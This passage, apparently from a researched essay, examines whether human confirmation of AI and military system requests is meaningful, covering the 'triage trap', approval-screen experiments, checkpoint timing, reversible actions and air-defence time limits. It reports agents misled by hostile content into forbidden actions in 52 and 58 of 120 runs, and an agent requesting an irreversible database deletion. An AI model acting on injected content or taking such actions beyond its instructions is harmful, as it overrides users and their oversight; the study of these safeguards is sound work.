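A confirmer can examine a request perfectly and still make a bad decision because the machine has already discarded the better options. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap". He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a person sees several possible targets, rather than only the one the machine recommends, but gives that one too much weight.

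Suppose the officer's system calculated a 50 per cent chance that the vehicle was a rocket launcher, a 40 per cent chance that it was a lorry and a 10 per cent chance that it was a mobile crane. If the system displays only the most likely match, she sees "rocket launcher". She might well have refused if she had seen all three. A system can also leave out alternative actions. The engineer's agent displayed a request to delete the database, but didn't offer the option of moving the data to cheaper storage.

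Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system watched the cameras in a hotel for his team. A man from the other team left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. He didn't fit what the system had learned to look for, so it gave that camera low priority. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left. The analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk. If the analyst's job had been to confirm the system's matches, he would never have been asked about this man.

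Planted requests test only what people do with the requests they receive, so they can't reveal this problem. An outsider would need a record of the options the system evaluated and dropped, and would have to check a sample of them. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes more time.

Showing every option would bring back the excess of information the system was meant to reduce. A reasonable minimum would be to show the second most likely identification, with its probability, and the option of waiting. Even this could mislead if the alternatives were poor enough to make the system's first choice look better than it was. Some proposals for human control would have people choose from a machine's list rather than simply approve an action, but this too is only as good as the process that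 drew up the list.

### Better requests and fewer of them

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better descriptions of requests help. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
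| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help a little more, but with only 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with either the log or the rearranged screen.

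If 1 per cent of requests were dangerous and people behaved as they did in this experiment, about 0.60 per cent of the requests they approved from the short description would be dangerous, compared with 0.28 per cent of those they approved from the best screen. The best screen is an improvement, but reviewers who catch nine in ten dangerous requests would reduce the figure to 0.10 per cent. The estimates from the experiment may be optimistic, because half of its requests were bad, far more than in ordinary use.

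A clearer screen can create a new danger if people trust it too much. Hossain and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and others, in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work more quickly but gave them false confidence. They suggest showing people deliberately wrong summaries next, to see whether anyone notices.

Better requests take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the engineer's sixty requests would have taken him 33 minutes, so he would have a strong reason to want fewer. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should stop for confirmation, which weighs the time a person spends on each check against the time lost by finding a mistake late and redoing the work. In the experiment, 48 people supervised agents that stopped at the model's checkpoints and agents that asked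 for confirmation only at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks, which shortened the tasks by 13.54 per cent on average.

This is evidence against leaving everything to a final check. It doesn't show whether people check more carefully when they receive fewer requests, because nobody in the comparison had to confirm every step. The model also assumes that people can redo the work after a mistake, which they can't do after an irreversible action. For the engineer, the most important check was the one just before the deletion, however little time it would save under the model.

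### Judging first, waiting and checking twice

The West Point cadets and the civilians advised by a robot all had to judge a target before they received any advice. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much judging first helped. A 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that making people think before they accept an AI system's advice ("cognitive forcing") can reduce their overreliance on it.

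Talbert suggests a milder version for targeting. The analyst would see the recommendation first, but would see the system's confidence only after recording an initial judgement. This might keep her from simply accepting the recommendation because of a figure like "97 per cent", but the recommendation itself could still influence her. He would also require the decision-maker to write one sentence explaining why the target meets the criteria. He offers no data for either idea, and he admits that people under pressure can complete such steps by rote. For example, an officer could write "matches launcher seen earlier" under every request.

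An enforced delay, such as an "approve" button that stays grey for half a minute, has a similar weakness, because the engineer could spend the time reading his email. Waiting helps most when new evidence may arrive in the meantime, as it probably would have in the Tornado case. Without new evidence, the officer would have gained little from another minute with the same line of text.

Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. The check is independent only if each nurse works out the dose from the prescription. If one tells the other the answer and asks her to agree, the second is confirming a colleague's conclusion, much as an officer might confirm a machine's.

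Two weak reviewers will miss most dangerous requests even if they work independently. If each catches 13.6 per cent, together they catch about 25 per cent. Catching 90 per cent would take 16 such reviewers, who would also block about 39 per cent of harmless requests if a single refusal were enough to block one. Two reviewers who each catch 70 per cent would together catch 91 per cent. These figures all assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they look at the same misleading screen.

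Talbert recommends that the person who finds a target should not also authorise the attack, and says that American practice for targets that appear at short notice already works much like this. The separation gives a second person a chance to object, but it needs more staff and takes longer.

### Making the act reversible

For software, the most reliable remedy may be to make actions reversible, so that less depends on the confirmation. If a delete command had moved the database to a holding area for a week, the engineer's company could have undone his mistake in a few minutes. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. Drafting an email is fully reversible, placing a trade that the bank can still cancel is partly reversible, and sending a wire transfer is irreversible. On this measure, they consider an agent that works alone but can only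 read data to be less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

A program can also block actions that break the user's instructions. Hossain and colleagues tested two agents on tasks containing hostile content meant to mislead them. The agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the block, and in 6 and 7 with it. Legitimate work fell slightly, with each agent completing four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when the program had only partial records of what an agent had done, it blocked whatever it couldn't verify, and completion of the harmless tasks fell to 77 per cent.

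These remedies don't work for every action. An army can't undo a missile strike the way a user can restore a deleted file, although it can sometimes keep watching a vehicle instead of attacking it. The remedies reduce the harm a careless confirmation can do, but they don't make it genuine. They also let an organisation request confirmation only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

### Decisions that must be made in seconds

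Air-defence crews may object that, with a minute to stop a missile, they can't write a rationale, consult a second officer and compare three possible identifications. Talbert agrees that some of his safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence and against swarms of drones. A mistaken refusal also does much more harm here than in software. If a crew rejected 3 per cent of genuine alarms, three missiles in every hundred would get through.

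The objection holds for the final minute, but most of the tests take no time during it. An army can measure its crews' competence by planting false alarms in drills, record every screen automatically, and check afterwards whether anyone suffered for refusing. Before a war starts, designers can build the screen to show an aircraft's altitude, speed and nearest civilian air route.

If drills show that crews catch almost no false alarms in the time they have, their approval has little value as evidence, and the army shouldn't present it as the safeguard. The tests then apply to the earlier decision to put the weapon in a mode where it fires unless someone stops it, or one where a crew approves every alarm. The commander who makes that decision may have hours to find out how often the system mistakes aircraft for missiles, check what is flying in the area, and hear from people who disagree. He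 can also limit his approval to a particular place and period.

The officer's army can't use the air-defence argument if she had 30 seconds only because other targets were waiting. An army that had to write down the reason for each time limit in advance would find it much harder to claim afterwards that the enemy had forced it to set that limit.
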